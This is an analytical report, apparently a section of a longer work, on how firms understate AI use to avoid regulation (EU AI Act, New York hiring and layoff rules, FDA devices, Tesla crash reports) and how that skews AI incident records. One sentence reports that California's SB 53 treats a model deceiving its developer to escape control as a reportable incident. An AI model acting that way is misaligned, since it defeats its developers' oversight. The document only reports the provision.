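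Letting employers decide whether a law covers them also distorts the regulator's figures. Suppose 200 employers in a city use hiring software that the law covers. Forty of them declare it, and the other 160 decide that the law doesn't apply to them and do nothing to comply. An inspector checks the 40 and finds that 36 have done everything the law requires. The official compliance rate is 90%, but the rate among all 200 employers is 18%. If the four that failed now decide that the law doesn't cover them either, the official rate rises to 100% while the true rate stays at 18%.

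### Three ways out of the high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Many are for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness or assessing asylum claims. A provider can avoid the high-risk rules by reaching any of the first three conclusions in this table.

| The provider's conclusion | What the high-risk rules make it record |
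|---|---|
| The software isn't an AI system | Nothing |
| It is AI, but not for a use on the list | Nothing |
| It is AI for a listed use, but qualifies for an exemption | A written assessment and a short entry in an EU database |
| It is high-risk | Full technical documentation and a longer entry in the database |

Providers that admit more about their products leave a better record for oversight. To claim the exemption, a firm has to admit that its product is AI and does a sensitive job, but it has nothing to register if it decides the product isn't AI.

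The European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave it unclear whether some common techniques "infer" and so count as AI. One is logistic regression, a statistical method that banks have used for decades to estimate probabilities from facts about a person, such as the chance that they will repay a loan. The guidelines exclude systems that improve, speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". A lender could read this as excluding its credit model. A regulator could reply that the passage is about making calculations faster, and that a model trained on repayment records has inferred its rules from data.

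The guidelines also exclude any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. The examples are harmless, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. But a firm could use the same test to exclude a more important model by showing that a simple rule does about as well, and the firm would run that comparison itself.

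Critics complained about this vagueness as soon as the Commission published the guidelines in February 2025. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples of what is in and out of scope. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) made a similar complaint. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. That is sensible, but it leaves an opportunistic firm as free to interpret the definition as a cautious one.

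### When the firm's own advertising counts

Whether a system is for a listed use depends on its "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. This seems to give providers a reason to describe their products modestly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to limit that. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them.

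Treating brochures as evidence would catch a firm that promotes its AI to customers but plays it down to regulators. It would do less about a firm that plays it down to everyone. A vendor could consistently describe its product as "document management for personnel departments" while knowing that some customers use it to rank applicants. A customer that changes a system's purpose in this way can become subject to the provider's duties, but it may not know this.

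### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider treat a system for a listed use as not high-risk if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The conditions are that it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case, or prepares material for a later assessment.

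The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret these conditions strictly. A system that sorts visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, but not if it also labelled them "useful" or "less useful". Scoring and ranking generally don't count as narrow procedural tasks. A tool does preparatory work if it gives an official the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends an outcome for the case.

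The European Commission says a provider also can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The work people do can still be evidence of how small the system's task is. Splitting a product into several harmless-looking modules doesn't exempt it either, since the draft calls for assessing them together if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

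Even a system that meets one of the four conditions loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, finances or reliability. Systems that give individuals credit scores or label job applicants "strong" or "low" would probably not be exempt. A provider that followed the draft in good faith would therefore exempt few of the products that most affect people's lives.

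But the provider makes the assessment. It must document why it thinks the exemption applies and register the system. National authorities can then request that documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. These are decent safeguards against abuse of the exemption, but they work less well against a provider that says its product isn't AI, because the authority has to discover the product before it can ask about it.

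### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU's amendments to the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the definition of an AI system and the four conditions for the exemption but postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

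The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems. Legislators kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. Providers must still state which condition for exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarize their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. A journalist or competitor will be able to see that a provider claims its hiring tool performs a "preparatory task", but not the provider's reasoning. National authorities can still request the full assessment, so the change mostly weakens outside scrutiny.

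The start date for registration is not entirely clear. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration article is in a later section. On a literal reading, registration could already apply, but registering an exemption from rules that don't yet apply would make little sense.

The high-risk rules will also exempt systems already on the market before the new start date, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and makes only small updates could stay outside the rules for years. The provider will also be the first to judge whether an update is significant. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

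The amendments handle safety components better. The provider's stated purpose determines whether a component has a safety function, and features for comfort or efficiency normally don't count. But a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety. A lift manufacturer can't avoid this classification by calling an AI door controller a convenience feature if a malfunction could crush someone. Annex III has no equivalent rule based on the consequences of failure rather than the provider's description.

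The Commission was still working on its high-risk guidelines after the amendments passed. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Since no provider has yet had to comply with the Annex III rules, nobody knows how many will claim the exemption or decide that their software isn't AI. New York City has had a similar law for longer.

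### What New York's missing notices mean

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The definition covers tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so an employer can't avoid the law by calling a tool "analytics".

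The human role matters much more, because the law applies only if a tool's score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's final rule, a tool does this when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that weights the software's score at 30% and the interview and references at 35% each is outside the law, but it would be covered if it changed those weights to 40%, 30% and 30%. Few recruiters think in such exact weights, so an employer has a lot of freedom to decide what its weights are.

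New York City narrowed the scope of its law on AI in hiring while writing the rule to implement it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote a study of the law, said it gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether it applies to them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

In that study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). Journalists and critics took this as a sign that many employers were disobeying the law. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, called the law "absolutely toothless" in an interview with SHRM, a professional body for personnel managers.

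The missing documents don't prove that employers broke the law, though the law may well be ineffective. If the students found no audit for an employer, the employer may use no such tool, or its tool may carry too little weight in decisions to be covered. It may have stopped using its tool to avoid the law, as *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports some did. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find, or ignored the law. The term "null compliance" refers to this inability to distinguish obedience from evasion.

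The range of possible compliance rates is wide. If 10% of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, the 18 audits would represent nearly half of them. If 80% did, the audits would represent about 6%. To estimate the actual rate, outsiders would need to know how many employers use these tools and how they use them.

Later counts have the same problem. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, had a report. More large employers than that probably use screening software that influences their hiring, but it is plausible that few of them concluded the software counted for more than any other factor.

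In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential breaches, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) by Langley, who writes for a firm called Bias Audit USA.

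The gap between one and 17 suggests that the city could have found many more potential breaches without any change to the law. But an employer could still answer some of them by arguing that its tool falls outside the definition. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their AI use or post audits. Many applicants don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

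The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In 2026 the New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. That study could supply some of the missing information about how many employers use them.

### How much human involvement is enough?

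In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules on technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Businesses that use such technology must comply from January 2027. A business can stay outside the rules by involving a person in the decision, but that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. California's separate rules on employment discrimination are broader, because they also cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision.

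Colorado's 2024 AI law would have covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The state postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, covers systems whose output materially influences the decision.

The differences matter in fairly ordinary cases. For example, a recruiter might read every application, see a label such as "strong" or "low" beside it, and have full authority to disagree with the label, but agree with it 95% of the time.

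| Rules | Would they cover the software? |
|---|---|
| New York City | Only if the label outweighs every other factor, overrules them or is the only one |
| California, privacy | Probably not, if the recruiter really analyses the application |
| California, employment discrimination | Yes |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes, if the label materially influences the recruiter |
| EU, from December 2027 | Almost certainly |

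California's privacy test is better than one based only on whether a person took part. A reviewer who spends four seconds on each case and looks only at the score would fail it. But the business decides whether its reviewers pass, and to check, an outsider would need records of what they read and for how long. Colorado's test is based on the effect of the output, which is closer to what an applicant cares about but harder to establish. Hiding some of the labels from recruiters would help measure that effect, but an employer has little reason to try this if the result might bring it within the law.

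Illinois relies less on such distinctions. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes amendments, in force since January 2026, that require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and forbid them from using it to discriminate. An employer can still fail to give notice, but it can't defend discrimination by saying that a recruiter made the final decision.

### What device makers tell regulators and customers

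Medical devices allow a more direct comparison because some of the documents makers give regulators are public. In the United States, leaving out the word "AI" affects what the public can find out about a device. The maker is still subject to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), since a device generally needs the agency's permission whatever technology it uses.

Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared advertising with public clearance summaries for devices that the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. These devices went through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They screened 3,500 devices, tried to obtain the summaries of the 1,100 that had them, and chose 119 with substantial software similar to that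 in known AI devices.

| Category | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and marketing both indicate AI | 44 | 37% |
| Neither mentions AI | 52 | 44% |
| Marketing hints at AI, with words such as "smart", but the summary doesn't mention it | 8 | 7% |
| Marketing claims AI or uses similar terms, but the summary doesn't mention it | 15 | 13% |

One of the 15 was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its maker advertised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics", but its clearance summary mentioned an algorithm and not AI. The study calls these 15 devices "discrepant". Another 44 devices had AI in both their advertising and their clearance summaries. The discrepant devices were a quarter of the two groups combined, so the mismatch was fairly common among products promoted as AI.

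The study can't show which description was wrong. The maker may have played down its AI in the summary, perhaps to make the device look more like an older one, or exaggerated the AI to sell the product. "Algorithm" and "predictive analytics" were enough to put a device among the 15, though neither term necessarily means AI. The FDA may also have received a fuller description in the confidential part of the application.

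The 52 devices with no mention of AI are a bigger gap for the study of understatement. Clark and colleagues counted these devices as consistent, but they could detect only contradictions, so this group would include any device whose maker hid its AI from both the public summary and customers. They also struggled to obtain marketing material because many companies released it only to potential buyers who asked for a demonstration.

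The FDA says it identifies devices for its public list of AI-enabled devices mainly by AI-related terms in the same summaries or by the devices' classification, and it warns that the list isn't comprehensive. A device may therefore stay off the list if its maker avoids those terms, and researchers who use the list to count AI devices will miss it. Clark and colleagues checked that each of the 15 devices was absent from the list and had no AI in its summary, but the list check is weaker evidence because a device's absence may largely result from its summary not mentioning AI.

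In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that makers say in both the public summary and the labelling that a device uses AI. It has also said it will look for ways to tag devices that contain large language models. These steps should help with makers that left AI out through habit or confusion, but a recommendation does less to stop makers from leaving it out on purpose.

### Disclaimers that contradict the product

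How strictly European law treats a product depends partly on what its maker says it is for. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) collected intended-use statements for radiology AI with a CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the EU. Vendors supplied or verified statements for 157 of the 203 products on a public website, and removing discontinued products and duplicates left 139.

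The researchers looked for six pieces of information in each statement, including the disease, the patients and the people meant to use the product. Only seven statements had all six, 78 had three or fewer, and 110 did not specify the type of patient. A hospital reading one of those 110 might not learn whether the system is suitable for children.

Fifty-six statements contained disclaimers, and in 13 of them the disclaimer contradicted the claim. One chest X-ray tool lists suspected abnormalities and shows where they are, but its statement says it isn't "a diagnostic device" or an aid in planning a patient's care. Six of the 13 had wording such as "not for diagnostic use". The other seven told doctors to follow the usual standard of care. That seems a weaker contradiction, because a tool can help with a diagnosis while doctors still examine the images themselves.

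The study didn't investigate why makers deny that their software helps with diagnosis, but they might have a regulatory motive. Fifty-two of the 139 products were in the lowest risk class under the EU's old device rules, where makers could usually certify their own products without an outside body. The newer rules put most diagnostic software in a higher class. A maker might also add a disclaimer to limit its liability, or copy it from an older document.

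The count of 13 cases is also rough. Vendors of 46 products never replied, and their statements may have been worse than those of the vendors that did. After a joint trial on 30 statements, only one researcher scored each remaining statement, though the team discussed uncertain cases. Some vendors may have sent a shortened version of what they gave regulators. But vendors openly sold all the products as AI, so the study shows that a firm can be open about using AI and still understate what it does.

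### The case for a narrow scope

Legislators have a good reason not to cover every piece of software that might be AI. A regulator that had to process paperwork for spam filters and sales forecasts would have less time for systems that decide who gets a job or a loan. Small firms would pay for advice about harmless products, and some would give up useful tools, as a few New York employers did. The European Commission says, as reassurance, that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the AI Act.

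An invented example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose firms use 100,000 software products, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and a regulator can inspect 500 a year. Under a narrow law, firms declare 2,000 products, including 600 of the dangerous ones, and random inspections would find about 150 dangerous products a year. If the law made firms declare all 100,000, the same number of inspections would find about five. The regulator would therefore find 30 times as many dangerous products under the narrow law, even though firms had kept 400 off the register.

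However, those 400 will never be inspected under the narrow law, and they may include the worst ones, because their makers have the most to gain from staying outside it. A regulator with a full list would also start with software for hiring, credit and medicine rather than choose at random, and if it chose well, the narrow law would lose much of its advantage.

The argument supports limiting the heavy duties more than it supports letting firms exempt themselves without a record. Legislators could extend the AI Act's treatment of exempt systems to firms that sell software for a listed use but say it isn't AI. Such a firm would have to keep a page explaining why it isn't, and show it to the regulator on request. Spam filters would need no page, because filtering spam isn't a listed use.

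A law could also cover every automated system that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, whether or not the system uses AI. It would apply to Cigna's claims-sorting program even if, as the company says, the program involves no AI. It would also apply to a spreadsheet that adds up points for each job applicant, and the employer using it might reasonably question the need for an audit.

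## How does unlabelled AI distort incident records and public views of risk?

Software that escapes an AI law can still attract attention by doing harm. If a lender's model keeps refusing good applicants, their complaints might lead a journalist or a regulator to the software. But people can record a failure as an AI incident only if they know that AI was involved, and they are less likely to know this when a firm understates its AI.

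### How a failure reaches the record

Before a harm is recorded as an AI incident, someone has to notice it, which is hard for a loan applicant who never sees other people's files. Someone then has to recognise that AI contributed to the harm and report it. Finally, whoever runs the database has to pick up the report and classify it as an AI incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar path as a funnel with five filters, and notes that the biases at each stage multiply.

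An example with invented numbers shows how much recognition alone can skew incident records. Suppose 1,000 AI failures happen in a year, half in chatbots that everyone knows are AI and half in scoring software with no AI label. If people recognise the AI in 90% of the chatbot failures and 10% of the others, and report half of the cases they recognise, they will report 225 chatbot failures and 25 scoring failures.

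| | Labelled chatbots | Unlabelled scoring software |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 500 | 500 |
| Failures that people recognise as AI | 450 | 50 |
| Failures in the record | 225 | 25 |

Chatbots caused half of the failures but make up 90% of the record. If journalists also preferred chatbot stories, 80% of the recognised chatbot failures might reach the record but only 20% of the recognised scoring failures. The record would then contain 360 chatbot failures and 10 scoring failures, and the chatbots' share would be 97%.

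Nobody can correct the record without knowing the recognition rate. The 25 recorded scoring failures could reflect 250 actual failures if people recognised 20% of them, or 1,000 if they recognised 5%. Trends are unreliable for the same reason. If a labelling rule raised recognition from 10% to 30%, recorded scoring failures would triple to 75 even if the software had not changed, and the firms that obeyed the rule would seem to have become more dangerous.

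### What the public databases collect

The two best-known collections of AI incidents depend heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly based on press reports. The OECD's monitor finds incidents automatically through Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD calls the incidents that reach the media "only the tip of the iceberg".

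Journalists can't report on AI that nobody has mentioned. The public learned about the role of the nH Predict algorithm in UnitedHealth's coverage decisions largely from a 2023 investigation by STAT, a health news site. Before that, a patient whose coverage ended early would have had little reason to report the case to an AI incident database.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database is not a representative sample of AI harms, and that incident data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often things go wrong. In the classification framework's examples, a chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral is very likely to be included, while a case of algorithmic bias that surfaces through a lawsuit is less likely to be. These examples are plausible, but they don't measure how much an AI label raises the chance of inclusion.

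*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the SEC, except Alphabet. The next private companies on its list were TikTok, Anthropic and X, all of which people already associate with AI or algorithms. This fits the invented example, but it is weak evidence, because these companies also have enormous numbers of users and may simply have more failures.

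The databases are also a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tried to build an index of incidents for insurers, found two opposing biases. More public interest in AI produces more reports, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the study, underreporting is probably by far the larger problem. Media attention also shifts between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain share while others fade.

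Labelling a product as AI doesn't help record harm that nobody notices. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that incident records over-represent sudden, alarming events. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never produce a reportable event, even though the whole family knows the chatbot is AI. The true number of chatbot failures is therefore uncertain too, and the record is incomplete even for products labelled as AI.

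Even when a case reaches a database, its cause is often unclear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) adds that companies usually keep their engineering fixes and internal decisions in unpublished records. The person classifying the case then has to rely on a news story, and the reporter may have relied on the company's press office.

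Incident records can also treat simple software as AI. The AI Incident Database includes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent false debt notices to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Robodebt mainly averaged people's yearly income across fortnights, which a spreadsheet could do. Including it is defensible because the harm came from automating a decision, but it means the database contains some failures of simple software while missing failures of AI that nobody identified as AI.

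### Medical devices

Reports about medical devices depend less on newspapers, because US law requires manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 such reports about devices on the agency's list of AI-enabled products. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 cases (25%), and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The share of reports in which AI might have contributed was therefore between 25% and 60%, even though everyone involved could have looked up that the device contained AI.

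The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices can omit those whose makers don't mention AI, so researchers who start from it will miss those devices' failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 devices on the list to the FDA's recall records and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the figure for all devices that went through the same process.

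Leaving out unlisted AI devices could make the 6.3% rate too low or too high. If most of them contain old, unremarkable software that rarely fails, adding them would lower the rate. If some makers avoided the word "AI" because they doubted their product, adding those devices would raise it. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so the figures exclude faulty models that makers quietly repaired in routine updates.

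### Tesla's crashes

In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered car makers to report certain crashes in which driver-assistance or self-driving software had been running within 30 seconds of the impact. For "Level 2" systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises, makers have to report only the more serious crashes. They have to report much smaller accidents if the car was using an automated driving system, which does the driving itself.

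In the first set of results, which covered about ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 Level 2 crashes. NHTSA warned against using these figures to compare manufacturers. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, whereas another maker might not hear about a crash unless a customer complains. Tesla drivers may also have used the software more. Tesla's record therefore looked worse than those of companies less able to detect their own crashes, which gives those companies little reason to improve their detection.

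Outsiders can see less of what happened in those crashes. Tesla has asked NHTSA to treat three details of each crash as confidential business information: the description, the software version and whether the system was on a suitable type of road. When The Washington Post sued for this data, Tesla argued in 2025 that releasing it would help competitors. A rival could learn something from a list of crashes by software version, but it's harder to see what it would gain from two sentences about a car hitting a parked lorry. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, lets the regulator publish its descriptions. Tesla's redactions leave the AI's involvement visible but prevent the public from judging how much it was to blame.

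Tesla has also described its software differently to customers and officials. It sold a package called "Full Self-Driving", but in late 2020 one of its lawyers told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that neither this package nor Autopilot, its simpler system, made a car autonomous. The correspondence became public the following March. The distinction mattered because companies testing autonomous cars in California needed a permit and had to report collisions and how often a human driver took over. Tesla had to do neither for customers trying out its software on public roads.

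Tesla's description to the regulator was probably accurate, because its drivers were supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The exaggeration was in the product's name, to which Tesla added the word "Supervised" in 2024. So this isn't a clear case of understatement. Still, the modest description determined which record a crash went into and how much detail was reported. That difference grew in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was that a car needed towing.

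### The new duties to report

Two newer laws require AI companies to report serious incidents themselves.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | December 2027 for Annex III uses, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
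| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |

The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents with high-risk systems are shortest for widespread harm and disruption of critical infrastructure. The start dates in the first row follow the most sensible reading of an inconsistent law. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, but not the article on incidents, which formally applied from August 2026. No provider has a high-risk system to report on until the classification rules apply.

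A provider of a high-risk system has to report once it finds that the system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. The company therefore decides whether an incident is recognised as reportable. If it has already decided that its software isn't AI, it will report nothing, and even investigators acting in good faith might never consider whether the Act applies. The reports that are filed should at least be more informative than news stories. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked signatories to describe the chain of events and the root cause, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

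SB 53 is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The incidents it lists mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and they include a model deceiving its developer to escape control. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. These rules are sensible for the largest laboratories, but those companies are already well known for making AI.

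Such duties could make the overall record more complete but also more lopsided, giving a worse impression of where AI fails. In the invented example, suppose a new law made companies report every recognised chatbot failure instead of half of them. The record would then hold 450 chatbot failures and still 25 scoring failures, so the chatbots' share would rise from 90% to about 95%.

### The box that no New York employer ticked

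New York tried to solve the problem of recognizing AI-related layoffs by asking employers directly. Under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, an employer with at least 50 staff generally has to tell the state 90 days before a large layoff. One threshold for a large layoff is 25 full-time employees, if they make up at least a third of the staff at the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

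In January 2025 New York Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to find out how many of these layoffs involved AI. Since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. An employer that ticks it then sees a second screen for specifying whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are*.

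By the end of January 2026, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and no employer had blamed AI (GovTech, *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*). The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked about adopting AI (HR Grapevine, *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*, 2026). The count was still zero in May, and Giella (2026) repeated it on 3 December in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. That article gives no newer total and uses the phrase "the year since" the change, so it may not cover notices from the rest of 2026.

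Employers elsewhere were more willing to attribute job cuts to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that American employers had attributed 54,694 cuts to AI by the end of November 2025, a little under 5% of that year's total. If the New York notices had followed the national pattern, employers would have attributed about 1,300 of the 28,300 job losses to AI. In an October 2025 survey of Goldman Sachs bankers, 11% of client companies were linking layoffs to AI, and 31% in technology, media and communications, according to Fortune's *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs* (2025). At the 11% rate, about 18 of the 162 employers that filed New York notices would have linked layoffs to AI.

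This looks like concealment, and employers had a motive. A company that ticks the box officially states that it replaced people with machines, and unions, reporters and its remaining staff can quote that statement. Before the form existed, Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) named employers' reluctance to admit such cuts as an obstacle to the policy.

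But "no" may often have been true. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in the region every August and publishes only totals, so firms have less reason to hide anything. In 2025, 1% of the service firms using AI said they had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, and no manufacturers did. If 1% of the 162 employers had laid off workers because of AI, the expected number of ticks would have been between one and two, with about a 20% chance of none.

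That calculation favours the employers, because all 162 had cut jobs and AI should have played a part more often among them than among firms in general. But the survey counts firms that dismissed even one person, while the form covers only large layoffs. The New York Fed also put the survey figure at 10% in 2024, and its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports 4% for 2026. At 4%, the chance that none of the 162 employers would have a reason to tick the box falls to about one in 700.

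The national figures may also be too high, because AI is a convenient excuse. The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* describes employers that hired too many people during the pandemic and now blame AI for layoffs. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab thinks that some also blame AI because blaming tariffs might anger the Trump administration. The research firm Forrester found that many companies attributing job cuts to AI had no mature system to do the work, and expected companies to quietly reverse more than half of these layoffs.

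Amazon's layoffs show how hard it can be to know which account to believe. When the company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, it said in its announcement that AI was changing business, and reporters linked the layoffs to AI. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and that the reason was the company's culture. If he was right, Amazon was correct to leave the AI box on the form empty. When a company blames AI in public but not on the form, the misleading statement may be the public one.

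The question is also unclear. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the state never amended the underlying law, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer, although Gutstein and Uddin call the box mandatory. The form doesn't define "automation", and some employers may think it asks whether automation was the only cause of a layoff rather than one of several.

The question is harder still when companies cut jobs to pay for AI. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), by the business researcher Mark Ma, describes companies that did this before buying the AI. No machine had taken over the employees' work when they left, so their employers could honestly leave the box empty, even though the employees would have kept their jobs without the AI plan.

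The most likely explanation for the first year, then, is that there were few AI layoffs and the form made them easy to leave out. This explanation becomes less convincing as AI layoffs become more common. Giella reports that employers attributed 142,393 American job cuts to AI in 2026 through the end of November, or 21% of the total. If the newer New York notices still contain no ticks, it will be hard to avoid concluding that some employers are hiding something.

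The state could investigate whether AI contributed to layoffs without relying on employers to admit it. Its labour department already contacts many employers about their notices and audits some of them, and an employment lawyer told Bloomberg Law that officials could interview the laid-off workers. The state would learn more from investigating 50 randomly chosen notices than from receiving another 750 with the box left empty. If auditors found no AI behind any of the 50, they could be fairly confident that it had contributed to fewer than about 6% of all the layoffs.

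An audit of layoff notices would miss jobs that companies never advertise. In the New York Fed's 2026 survey, about 15% of service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, nearly four times the share that had laid anyone off. The AI Labor Information Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2026, would require companies with more than 50 employees to report each year on jobs they did not refill because of AI. The bill was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

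Layoff notices from other states will soon allow a comparison with New York. Connecticut's rule on AI in layoff notices took effect in October 2026, and California's starts in July 2027. California's rule leaves the existing thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. If a national company cites AI in its California notices but never in New York, for the same kind of job and in the same round of cuts, the omission in New York will look much more deliberate.

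### Do people know when they are using AI?

Most people use some AI without realising it. In a Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 American adults in late 2024, 99% had used at least one of six common products containing AI in the previous week. The products included navigation apps, weather apps and streaming services. Yet 64% did not realise they had been using AI.

Part of that gap may come from disagreement about what "AI" means. Someone who says that a weather app isn't AI could still know that a computer model makes the forecast. The Pew Research Center avoided some of this problem in December 2022 by asking roughly 11,000 Americans to pick out the use of AI from a list of alternatives. Only 30% got all six questions right. About two-thirds recognised AI in fitness trackers and customer service chatbots, but only about half recognised it in email spam filters, one of its oldest and most common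 uses.

People are also less sure which products use AI than what AI is. In a 2024 Ipsos survey across 32 countries, 67% said they had a good understanding of what AI was, and 52% said they knew which types of product used it. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so the true figures are presumably lower.

None of these surveys shows that companies caused the ignorance. Email providers have never hidden their use of spam filters, but most users have never thought about how the filters work. The surveys are also getting old, and people have had much more contact with chatbots since. That contact may have taught them to notice AI in general, or it may have led them to equate AI with chatbots.

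### When one system's failure discredits another

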